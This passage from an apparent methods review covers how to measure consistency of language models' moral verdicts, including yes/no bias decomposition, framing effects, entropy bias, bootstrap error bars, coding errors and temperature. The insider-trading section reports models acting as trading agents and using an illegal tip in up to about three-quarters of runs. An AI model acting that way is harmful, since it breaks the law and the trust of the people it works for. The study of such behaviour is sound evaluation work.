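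The yes-or-no part uses flip pairs, which are two forms of a question that differ in a single feature. One such pair is "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the rule-breaking course when this takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The symmetric part, $z$, estimates the stance, because a pull toward "yes" raises one probability and lowers the other. The antisymmetric part, $b$, estimates that pull, because the stance affects both probabilities alike. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Its $z$ is 0.2 and its $b$ is −0.6, so it slightly favors the act and has a strong bias toward answering "no". A model that always says "no" has a $z$ of 0 and a $b$ of −1.

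To separate the word from its position, Huang calculated $b$ once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two values is the word effect, and half the difference is the position effect:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

Added together, they equal the apparent bias that an ordinary test with "yes" printed first would report.

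The word effect still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict. To separate them, a further test used neutral labels, such as "A for yes or B for no". It crossed "approve" and "oppose" with both assignments of the letters and both printed orders, making eight versions. Averaging over all eight cancels the stance and any pull toward a letter or a position, leaving only verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict whatever the question.

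| Model, with no reasoning | Apparent bias | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A coherent model would answer "yes" to half of the questions, since approving of an act means not opposing it. Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to only about 5% of them when "yes" was printed first, and to about a quarter when "no" was printed first, because the position effect then favored "yes".

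With neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna gave the affirmative verdict in about 71% of the balanced trials, whereas a coherent model would have done so in 50%. The model would still look nearly unbiased in an ordinary test. It also favored the affirmative verdict with four other pairs of labels and at every reasoning setting, with values from +0.16 to +0.42.

Saying "no" to both questions can be coherent, because someone who is neutral neither approves nor opposes. But a neutral model should also reject both when answering with letters, which would produce a negative verdict attachment, and Sonnet 4.5's was close to zero. Sonnet 4.5's figures are less secure than the others because only 43% of the planned sets of yes-or-no forms yielded complete, readable answers, and its result for the letters comes from 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

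Luna's result depends on how the question is reversed. "Yes" is always the affirmative verdict in a plain yes-or-no question, so a general attachment of +0.42 should have shown up in the word effect, unless an aversion to the word "yes" cancelled it. Huang repeated the test with fully rewritten questions, so that "yes" endorsed one course of action in the first version and the opposite course in the second. Luna's attachment then fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 in three sets of labels, too small to distinguish from zero, and its word effect changed from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions and may not extend to other ways of asking.

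### Biases that clear cases hide

The choice of dilemmas also affects the size of each bias. Huang describes each flip pair with the formula

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the stance from the ratings, $m$ is the model's susceptibility to the feature, and $s$ is small if the model switches sharply from one verdict to the other. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is undecided, with a stance of 0, $p_+$ is 0.73 and $p_-$ is 0.27, so the bias is 0.46. At a stance of 0.8, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, and the bias is only 0.04. A test made up of easy cases would make this model look almost immune.

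Gemini 3 Flash's biases were near zero, but only three of its dilemmas were close to a tie, so most of the test could hardly have revealed a bias. GPT-5.4-mini had 17 dilemmas close to a tie, so its lack of a word effect is more informative.

Huang also used the values fitted for Haiku 4.5 to predict its average biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes-or-no answers. The word effect was −0.49, compared with a prediction of −0.44, and the position effect was −0.32, compared with a prediction of −0.37. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have worked better for position.

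### Checking against free text

If the answer format causes these biases, removing the format should leave only the model's judgment. Models in 21 of the configurations stated in their own words what they would do, without options or labels, and two families of judge models classified the 23,035 responses. Both families found the same clear decision in 97.5% of them. In the remaining cases, the judges disagreed only about whether the response had committed to a course of action. The instructions partly explain the high rate of clear decisions, since at least one version of the prompt said "You must decide".

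For the median configuration, the free-text verdicts correlated at 0.87 with both the stance from the ratings and $z$ from the yes-or-no questions. So all three methods order the dilemmas in much the same way. A correlation can't show whether they also agree on how favorable the verdicts are to breaking the rule, because it would stay the same if one method shifted every verdict toward breaking the rule by the same amount.

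### Framings that were new dilemmas

Lee tried to separate sampling from framing in a study of value conflicts, using 366,120 forced choices at a temperature of 0. The models repeated 91.7% to 98.6% of their choices when they received the same questions weeks later. Each condition, such as security against tradition in an urgent medical case, also had five narrative framings. But all five produced the same choice in only 57.4% to 69.2% of conditions, depending on the model. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from sensitivity to framing, not random noise.

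The two percentages cannot be compared directly, because five answers are less likely to be unanimous than two. When five binary choices are not unanimous, they split either 4 to 1, so 6 of the 10 pairs agree, or 3 to 2, so 4 pairs agree. Agreement between two framings must therefore be between 74% and 83% for the least consistent model, and between 82% and 88% for the most consistent one. Both ranges are still below the repeat agreement, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears.

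A more serious problem is that the framings were not equivalent. The prompt gave the model the two values and the circumstances, and told it to construct a concrete dilemma before choosing, so each framing was a new story. In one, security might mean protecting a hospital ward from an outbreak, and tradition might mean a family's funeral customs. In another, the threat could be minor and the custom central to someone's life. A sensible judge could choose differently in these cases, so the lower figure measures how far a model's priorities carry over between situations, not how it responds to paraphrases.

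The option order may have contributed too. Lee balanced it across the whole test, but the paper does not specify whether it stayed the same within each set of five. With five choices between two options, at least three must agree. The paper reports this agreement in 100% of conditions and takes it as evidence of stable preferences, but it would occur even if the choices were random.

In a cleaner test, researchers would fix the set of stories in advance, write several paraphrases of each, and give the model every paraphrase repeatedly with the options in both orders. They could then separate the variance between stories from the variance between wordings of one story.

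### Few wordings, or hand-picked ones

Variance estimates based on a few wordings are imprecise. If the effects of wording follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval based on three wordings runs from about 0.3 to 40 times the estimate, even without sampling noise. With five wordings it runs from 0.4 to 8 times the estimate, and with 30 from 0.6 to 1.8 times. More runs of the same wordings don't narrow these intervals. For the same reason, Huang's confidence intervals depend on at most 18 dilemmas, despite the 1.35 million trials.

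Using only a few wordings also makes it hard to generalize about option order. In the invented data, printing "no" first lowered the share of "yes" by 0, 20, 20, 60 and 20 points under the five wordings. The average drop is 24 points, but a 95% interval for the average over all similar wordings runs from −3 to 51. The order effect is fairly clear for these five wordings, but we can't conclude from them that it would appear with others.

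Hand-picked wordings create a different problem because they don't represent any larger population. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three prompt styles (a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval) as a sample from all commonly used strategies. Styles chosen for being different could vary more than the prompts people ordinarily write, or less if common styles are missing. A researcher who picks wordings by hand can still report how much the verdicts vary among them, but can't justify treating that figure as an estimate for wordings in general.

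The wording variance, like the overall share of "yes", depends on which wordings are included. Adding the three near-copies of A from the earlier example lowers the raw figure from 0.064 to 0.049. A researcher also can't tell from the variance whether the model reacted to a superficial phrase in D or to the fact that D is a different question.

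## Statistical and coding error in the scores

A consistency score is an estimate from a limited number of answers. Some scores are also biased, meaning they are too high or too low on average. Adding more dilemmas makes the average steadier but does not remove the bias.

### Too little entropy, too much divergence

Entropy calculated from a few samples is too low on average. A model that says "yes" 90% of the time has a true entropy of 0.469 bits, but ten samples have a 35% chance of all being "yes", which gives an estimated entropy of 0. The average estimate from ten samples is 0.385 bits.

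The error arises because the entropy curve bends downward, so random scatter in the observed shares lowers the average. With $M$ samples, the observed share of verdict $k$ has a variance of $p_k(1-p_k)/M$, and the second derivative of $-p\ln p$ is $-1/p$. A second-order approximation for $K$ verdicts is then

$$E[\hat H] \approx H - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}\cdot\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{M} = H - \frac{K-1}{2M}$$

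The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.443 bits. For two verdicts and ten samples, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.05 nats, or 0.072 bits. The actual shortfall in the example is 0.084 bits, because the approximation gets worse when one verdict is nearly certain.

Divergence between wordings has the opposite bias. It equals the marginal entropy minus the average entropy within wordings. With $W$ wordings, the marginal entropy comes from $WM$ samples and is only slightly too low, while each wording's own entropy comes from $M$ samples and is much too low. If a model is indifferent to the wording, the expected divergence is still about

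$$\frac{(K-1)(W-1)}{2WM}$$

With five wordings, ten samples each and two verdicts, the divergence expected from chance alone is 0.04 nats, or 0.058 bits. The invented data have a divergence of 0.264 bits, and chance alone would produce one this large in roughly one test in a thousand. Subtracting the expected noise leaves 0.206 bits and raises question-form consistency from 0.736 to about 0.79. Without wording D, the divergence is 0.033 bits, less than the 0.054 bits expected from chance with four wordings.

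The bias can also distort comparisons within a study. Scherrer and colleagues sampled each question form five times for clear scenarios and ten times for ambiguous ones. A model that chose at random under all six forms would have an average question-form consistency of about 0.86 on the clear scenarios and 0.94 on the ambiguous ones. It would seem more sensitive to wording on the clear scenarios only because it had answered each question form fewer times there.

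Free text makes the problem harder because nobody knows how many different meanings a model could produce. McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general. One remedy comes from ecologists, who must allow for species they haven't yet seen. If seven of ten answers share a meaning and the other three each have a meaning of their own, the estimated chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is three in ten. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tested a correction based on this idea with five small models and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from ten answers with the entropy of 100 answers. The correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and by more than half on biomedical questions.

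For verdicts, pairwise agreement avoids the bias because it never compares an answer with itself. Its average over repeated tests equals the true probability that two answers match, even with only two answers per wording. In the invented data, the disagreement across wordings minus the disagreement within a wording gives a wording effect of 13.9 points, which therefore needs no correction.

### More runs, more wordings or more dilemmas

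More runs reduce the sampling noise in each dilemma's score and the bias in its entropy estimate. More wordings better capture how the model reacts to different phrasings of a question. Only more dilemmas can show whether the result extends beyond the ones tested.

Repeating each question brings diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

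A similar calculation helps in planning a consistency study. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average wording effect over $D$ dilemmas, each with $W$ wordings and $M$ runs per wording. If the errors are roughly normal, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\left[\tau^2 + \frac{8}{W-1}\left(\sigma_w^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M}\right)^2\right]}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between dilemmas, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_e^2$ is the sampling variance. The table assumes values of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.13, which imply an average wording effect of 6 percentage points. Every row uses 3,000 calls.

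| Dilemmas | Wordings per dilemma | Runs per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 points |
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 1.5 points |
| 300 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 point |
| 750 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 point |

The plan with 300 dilemmas is the best choice because it is as precise as the one with 750 but needs far fewer dilemmas, and five wordings give some idea of which dilemmas are sensitive. At least some wordings need a second run to measure the noise floor.

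The cost of checking paraphrases by hand could change this choice. The plan with 300 dilemmas requires 1,200 paraphrases, and checking them may cost more than the calls, while 60 dilemmas require only 240. The choice could also change if the study measures entropy, because two runs are far too few to estimate it. For a model that answers "yes" 80% of the time, the average estimate from two runs is 0.32 bits, while the true value is 0.72.

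### Error bars by dilemma

Answers to the same dilemma are not independent evidence about a model's general consistency. If a dilemma is a close call, the model's answer will probably flip in many runs and under many wordings. Suppose a study collects 50 comparisons on each of 100 dilemmas, and flips within a dilemma have a correlation of 0.4. The variance of the average flip rate is then $1 + 49 \times 0.4$, or 20.6, times what it would be with independent comparisons. The 5,000 comparisons give about as much information as 243 independent ones, and a standard error calculated as if they were all independent is about 4.5 times too small.

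Miller found the same kind of error in ordinary benchmarks. One reading test had many questions about each passage, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get error bars that respect the grouping:

1. Draw as many dilemmas as the study contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn dilemma together and recalculate the score.
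3. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For kappa, step 2 includes recalculating chance agreement, which depends on the mix of verdicts in the drawn dilemmas. To compare two models, the researcher draws the same dilemmas for both and records the difference between their scores in each round. This usually gives a narrower interval for the difference than drawing dilemmas separately for each model, since the same dilemmas tend to be difficult for different models. The bootstrap does not remove bias, so it will not correct an entropy estimate that is too low.

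Confidence intervals based on few dilemmas tend to be too narrow. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* resampled its 18 main dilemmas 20,000 times to compute intervals, then used simulations to check how often such intervals contain the true value. The 95% intervals contained it about 90% of the time on average and 63% of the time in the worst case. The dilemmas may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 12 stories, some of which appear in one version about acting and another about failing to act, so it would be safer to resample whole stories.

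Error bars can leave out the variation between dilemmas when the results don't need to generalize to other cases. A hospital that will only ask a model about ten fixed cases could compute them this way, but its estimate would then apply to those ten cases alone.

### Errors in turning text into verdicts

Before any of these calculations, a person or a program has to classify each response as a verdict. Suppose a judge model misclassifies "yes" as "no", or the reverse, with probability $\varepsilon$, independently for each response. Two identical verdicts then appear to differ whenever the judge misclassifies exactly one of them, which has probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. With an error rate of 5%, a perfectly consistent model appears to give different verdicts in 9.5% of pairs.

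Random coding errors make a model look noisier and less sensitive to wording than it is. They pull every observed share of "yes" toward 50%, which multiplies the squared difference between two wordings by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, or 0.81 for a 5% error rate. At that rate, a true effect of 13.9 points would appear as 11.3.

Errors that are not independent can do more damage. If the judge always reads "I would wait" as "no", and one wording tends to elicit that phrase, the study will report a wording effect that comes from the judge. Running the judge twice won't reveal this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how well aligned models' sentence completions were. Haiku gave the same rating 94% of the time when rerun, but its kappa with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only 0.65.

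The difficulty of coding answers also depends on the categories. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* required the models to state a decision, and two families of judges agreed on 99.3% of answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to sort free-form advice into five verdicts. The two coders agreed on 66.1% of a sample weighted toward ambiguous cases, with a kappa of 0.57. On the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator, they agreed 88.7% of the time.

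Those figures give a rough idea of how much coding error could add to a flip rate. If the two people made errors independently and never made the same one, each misclassified about 19% of the replies. A coder with that error rate would create flips on 19% of posts even if the model's verdict never changed. Coding error could therefore account for a substantial part of the 55% reported for free replies, but not all of it.

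### Negated questions and lost abstentions

Coding errors that depend on the wording can even reverse the direction of an effect. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

- He should rob the store.
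- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Each model answered every version 30 times at a temperature of 0.7, for a planned total of 26,880 responses. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with a positive proposal and disagreement with a negative one as endorsing the act. By this binary count, four small open models endorsed the act 24% of the time under the plain proposal, 77% under its negation and 100% under the last version. The corresponding rates for eight US commercial models were 25%, 34% and 57%.

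Two people then coded 198 responses as supporting the act, opposing it, permitting it without requiring it, undecided or refusing. Of the 102 responses that the binary count treated as endorsements, 39 (38.2%) did not endorse the act. In 25 of those 39 the model opposed the act, and in most of the others it was undecided or refused to answer. The errors were concentrated in certain wordings. None of the nine apparent endorsements under the plain proposal was miscounted, compared with 26 of 57 under the last version.

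| Proposal | Endorsement, binary count | Endorsement, human coding |
|---|---|---|
| Should | 28% | 34% |
| Should not | 42% | 26% |
| Should not save, if it requires the act | 65% | 42% |

The binary figures in the table weight the study's three groups of models by their size. In these figures, endorsement rose by 14 points under simple negation, while in the human coding it fell by 8. The human figures rest on few responses, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the binary coding accounts for much of the dramatic result for small models, since the human-coded rates under negation were between 32% and 36% in all three groups.

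Some of the miscounted responses are still inconsistent in another way. The models gave their decision before their reasoning, and in 13.1% of the coded responses the reasoning contradicted the decision. The rate was 31.8% for the small open models. They may have misunderstood what it means to disagree with a "should not" statement, in which case the study measured their grasp of the answer format as well as their moral judgment.

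A judge model did not solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini matched the human label on 81.3% of responses, but it never labeled a response as undecided or refusing, although 23 of the 198 were. Elkins and Chun detected this with macro-F1, which scores each category from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms, and then averages the scores with equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.88 on support and on opposition and zero on the other three categories, for an average of 0.351. GPT-5-mini labeled every response as support or opposition. Both are small models, so the result doesn't rule out better judges, but it shows why overall accuracy is a poor check when abstentions are rare.

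### Refusals and unreadable answers

Dropping answers that fit no category can make a model look much more consistent. Suppose ten responses include six "yes" answers, one "no" and three refusals. If refusal counts as a verdict, 60% of pairs disagree and the entropy is 1.30 bits. Without the refusals, 29% of pairs disagree and the entropy is 0.59 bits. Refusals belong in the score when it is meant to reflect what users experience.

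Refusals can also depend on settings unrelated to the dilemma. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer nearly all of 480 rating questions about two veterinary dilemmas when reasoning was turned off, and none when it had a fixed reasoning budget.

An unreadable answer is different, because the model may have given a clear verdict that the software failed to recognize. In the same study, the strict reader recognized only 65% of Sonnet 4.6's yes-or-no answers at maximum reasoning. Nearly all of the rest were recoverable, since the model had put its answer in bold with a period inside the markers. The recognition rate ranged from 44% to 78% depending on the verb and the option order, and it was higher on dilemmas where the model had a strong view. Keeping only the readable answers would therefore over-represent the easy dilemmas, where verdicts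 are steadiest.

Scores that need complete sets of answers lose even more data. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning gave readable answers to 81% of the yes-or-no forms, but the analysis needed readable answers to all four forms in a set. Only 43% of the sets were complete, which is the share expected if failures were independent (0.81⁴).

Researchers should first fix the program that reads the answers, then report how many answers are still missing under each wording. They can also give the range of possible scores. If 10 of 100 comparisons are flips and another 10 have missing answers, dropping those with missing answers gives a flip rate of 11%, but the true rate could be from 10% to 20%.

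### Do the scores agree with people, or with one another?

Even a precise score may not match what people would call consistent. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had three small open models answer 100 prompts ten times each, and asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were. Half the prompts were reading-comprehension questions and half were real messages to chatbots. The best automatic scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the human ratings of each prompt's consistency.

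For individual pairs of answers, the scores matched human ratings less closely on the real messages, and no score was best in every case. One embedding score reached a correlation of 0.91 for Llama on the reading questions but only 0.53 for Mistral, where BERTScore did better. None of the prompts was chosen to test moral judgment, and SaGE's correlation with human labels on moral answers was lower, at about 0.6. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because raters may overlook a single "not" that reverses the advice.

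The choice of score can change which model looks most consistent. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Qwen had the lowest flip rate of the four models under persuasion cues and the highest under changes in point of view. Elkins and Chun ranked models by the gap between their highest and lowest endorsement rates over the four proposals. This gap is biased upward because chance alone makes some rates higher than others. GPT-5.1 was the most stable model by this measure, with a gap of 0.179, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 0.181. Subtracting the gap that simulations produced without any framing effect put Gemini first, with 0.073 to GPT-5.1's 0.157.

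Neither ranking is reliable. With only 14 dilemmas, the 95% interval for the uncorrected gap runs from 0.03 to 0.36 for both models. Elkins and Chun draw conclusions only about groups of models. A researcher who wants to publish a ranking can recalculate it in each bootstrap round and report how often each model comes first.

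## Temperature and decoding

For a one-word answer, simple arithmetic gives the effect of temperature on consistency. Dividing the logits by the temperature $\tau$ raises the odds of "yes" to the power $1/\tau$. If a model says "yes" with probability $p$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model choosing between two answers picks one with a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 9 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. Raising it to 2 lowers the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Two runs of the identical prompt would then disagree 2.4% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 18% at 1 and 37.5% at 2.

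*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared the sampled moral verdicts of two open models with their token probabilities. With the temperature set to 1, the verdicts matched an effective temperature of 1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen.

Longer answers don't follow the formula, because temperature affects every token before the verdict. The answer at temperature 0 is not always the model's most common answer at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a reply starts with "Yes" 40% of the time, "I" 35% and "Honestly" 25%, and that "Yes" always leads to advice to tell the friend while the other two always lead to advice against it. Greedy decoding would always pick "Yes", even though 60% of the replies at temperature 1 advise against telling.

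### Steadier answers, wider gaps between wordings

The table applies the formula to the invented data set, treating the observed shares of "yes" as exact probabilities. (This is why agreement within a wording is 0.808 at a temperature of 1 and not 0.787, the earlier estimate from ten draws.)

| Temperature | "Yes" under B, C and E | "Yes" under D | Agreement within a wording | Agreement across wordings |
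|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 0.679 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.808 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 16% | 0.933 | 0.654 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.600 |

Lowering the temperature removes the sampling noise, but it also fixes wording D at "no". Agreement across wordings therefore falls to 0.60, the same as for the most common verdicts and lower than at a temperature of 1. As the temperature falls, A, B, C and E agree with each other more often but with D less often. For a user who happens to ask the question as in D, the chance of getting the same verdict as most other users drops from 30% to zero.

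Majority voting, which means asking several times and keeping the most common verdict, has the same effect. With five votes, the model says "yes" 99% of the time under B, C and E and 16% of the time under D, almost exactly as it does when the temperature is halved. With more votes, agreement across wordings again approaches 0.60. But voting also works on models that have no temperature setting, and it finds the most common verdict even when greedy decoding would miss it.

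### SaGE's temperature test

Bonagiri and colleagues tried a similar comparison on free-text answers. For each of the 500 questions from their validation, they gave a model either the same question five times or five paraphrases of it, at several temperatures. Answers to the repeated question became less consistent as the temperature rose, while the consistency of answers to the paraphrases barely changed. They conclude that consistency is "an intrinsic property of LLMs" and not a function of temperature.

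The invented model shows much the same pattern. As temperature rises from near 0 to 1, its agreement within a wording drops from 1 to 0.81, while its agreement across wordings rises only from 0.60 to 0.65. Temperature has a large effect on this model's answers, but the score across wordings stays nearly flat because a higher temperature adds sampling noise, which lowers agreement, and narrows the gap between wording D and the others, which raises it.

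Using text similarity as the measure could also flatten the line. Answers to five different prompts already differ in phrasing at temperature 0, so raising the temperature can reduce their similarity less than it can for five identical answers.

The experiment supports the practical conclusion that lowering the temperature won't eliminate sensitivity to wording. Calling the sensitivity "intrinsic" goes further than that, because the score mixes the effects of wording and sampling and would change with a different set of paraphrases. Collecting several answers per paraphrase at each temperature would show whether the two effects offset each other.

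### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Although Bonagiri and colleagues describe responses at temperature 0 as completely deterministic, this holds in theory but usually not when the model runs on a shared server.

When Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different texts. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the cause is batching, rather than parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch influences the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control how busy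 the server is. After the lab rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Serving software has begun to adopt such operations, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). But they can halve the speed, so providers have a reason not to use them.

The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small open model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. For a yes-or-no answer, a gap of 0.05 means a split of about 51 to 49. In bfloat16, a coarser number format common in deployed models, the shifts were eight times as large.

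A one-word verdict should therefore be stable at temperature 0 unless the model is close to undecided. Long answers contain many more possible near-ties. In the same study, 53.8% of a small model's solutions to math problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Checking only one text length can miss the problem, since one model showed no batch effect on texts of 512 tokens but a clear one on texts of 256.

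The resulting variation seems modest in moral tests. The models Madur tested seldom changed their verdicts between runs. Madur set the temperature to 0 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen and still reports some variation. Across all configurations, including those at default settings, the ethical theory a model named as the basis for its verdict was less stable than the verdict and varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.

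The model itself can change over weeks or months. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list model version and routing among the hidden conditions of a commercial service, which fixing the random seed usually can't control. Google withdrew its Gemini 3 Pro preview on March 9, 2026, so *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) had to run part of its temperature check on the successor model.

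### Models without a temperature setting

Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for many leading models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward reject any value other than the default and that Gemini 4 Argon ignores the setting. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 says to omit the temperature unless reasoning is turned off, which OpenAI does not allow for GPT-6 Astra. Of the 205 models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 had no temperature control, and 25 more did not accept a seed.

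An ignored temperature setting is worse than a rejected one because the researcher may not notice and may report a temperature of 0 that never took effect. OpenAI's own interface returns an error when a request to a reasoning model includes a temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but that the model then uses its default temperature.

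### The insider-trading sweep

The largest temperature effect in a moral test comes from Libert and colleagues. They put seven models in the role of a trading agent with an illegal tip and ran each model 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.

DeepSeek V3.1 traded on inside information in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small 3.2 stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as the temperature rose. A test of DeepSeek at temperature 0 alone would have suggested that it rarely trades on inside information.

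Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule. GPT-5's result is little evidence about the effect of temperature, because models in the GPT-5 family don't accept the temperature parameter, so the sweep probably repeated the default setting eleven times.

Repeating a set of 300 runs at a fixed temperature changed the rule-breaking rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. If those figures are the gaps between the highest and lowest of the six repeated sets, they are about what chance predicts. Six sets of 300 independent draws would typically span 7 points at a true rate of 50% and 3 points at 5%. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is surprising because a deterministic model would break the rule in either all of the runs or none. DeepSeek's rate of 5.3% means that 16 of 300 supposedly identical runs ended differently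 from the rest.

Other studies found that temperature had much less influence. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries on various traits at six temperatures, and the rankings barely changed (the average rank correlation with the results at temperature 1.0 was at least 0.976). *EMNLP* (2025) also found that temperature had only a minor effect on the moral profiles of 14 models. Both results average over many questions, so large shifts on individual questions could cancel out. The insider-trading sweep, however, tested only one scenario, which may be unusually sensitive to temperature.

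### A robustness score with no upper limit

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, a paper they revised in 2026, turned sampling noise into a score. They had 15 models play 100 personas and answer the 30 items of a moral foundations questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model rated each item ten times per persona at a temperature of 0.1. Moral robustness is one divided by the average standard deviation of those ratings:

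$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}$$

The scores ranged from 3.27 for DeepSeek V3 to 107.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek's score corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.31, roughly what results if one rating in every set of ten differs from the others by one point. Claude's corresponds to 0.009, as if that happened in only one set out of 34.

For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues also calculated the score directly from the probabilities of the six digits, so they could plot it against temperature without new samples. Samples from the smaller models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 agreed well with the curves. Robustness fell steeply as the temperature rose, but the order of the five models stayed the same.

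The score grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0, because all the probability moves to the top rating and the standard deviation in the denominator shrinks to nothing. For an item on which the model hesitates between two adjacent ratings whose logits differ by $g$,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} = e^{g/2\tau} + e^{-g/2\tau}$$

If a model's answers to a binary question split 90/10 at a temperature of 1, the reciprocal of the standard deviation of a single answer is 3.3. It rises to 9.1 at a temperature of 0.5 and to about 59,000 at 0.1. At 0 it diverges unless the two answers are exactly tied, though in practice rounding differences can also keep it finite.

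Statements such as "33 times more robust" therefore apply only at the chosen temperature. If one model has a gap of 1 on every item and another has a gap of 2, the second is 1.4 times as robust at a temperature of 1 and 148 times as robust at 0.1. At 0.1, an item with a gap of 0.5 adds about 1,800 times as much to the average standard deviation as an item with a gap of 2, so the score mostly reflects how often a model's top two ratings are nearly tied. The plain average standard deviation would be easier to interpret, since it can't exceed 2.5 on this scale and is 0 for a model that never varies.

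Robustness measures consistency under resampling only. A second score, susceptibility, measures how much the average ratings differ between personas. It ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04, changed less with temperature than robustness did, and was unrelated to robustness across the 15 models. Because ratings are supposed to change with the persona, susceptibility cannot replace a paraphrase test.

### The Greatest Good Benchmark's criterion

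Marraffini and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5 to test whether a model has a moral preference at all. They reasoned that if a model's position changed greatly from run to run, they had not elicited one, and they discarded 5 of the 30 averages for this reason. They note in a footnote that a temperature of 0 made no relevant difference.

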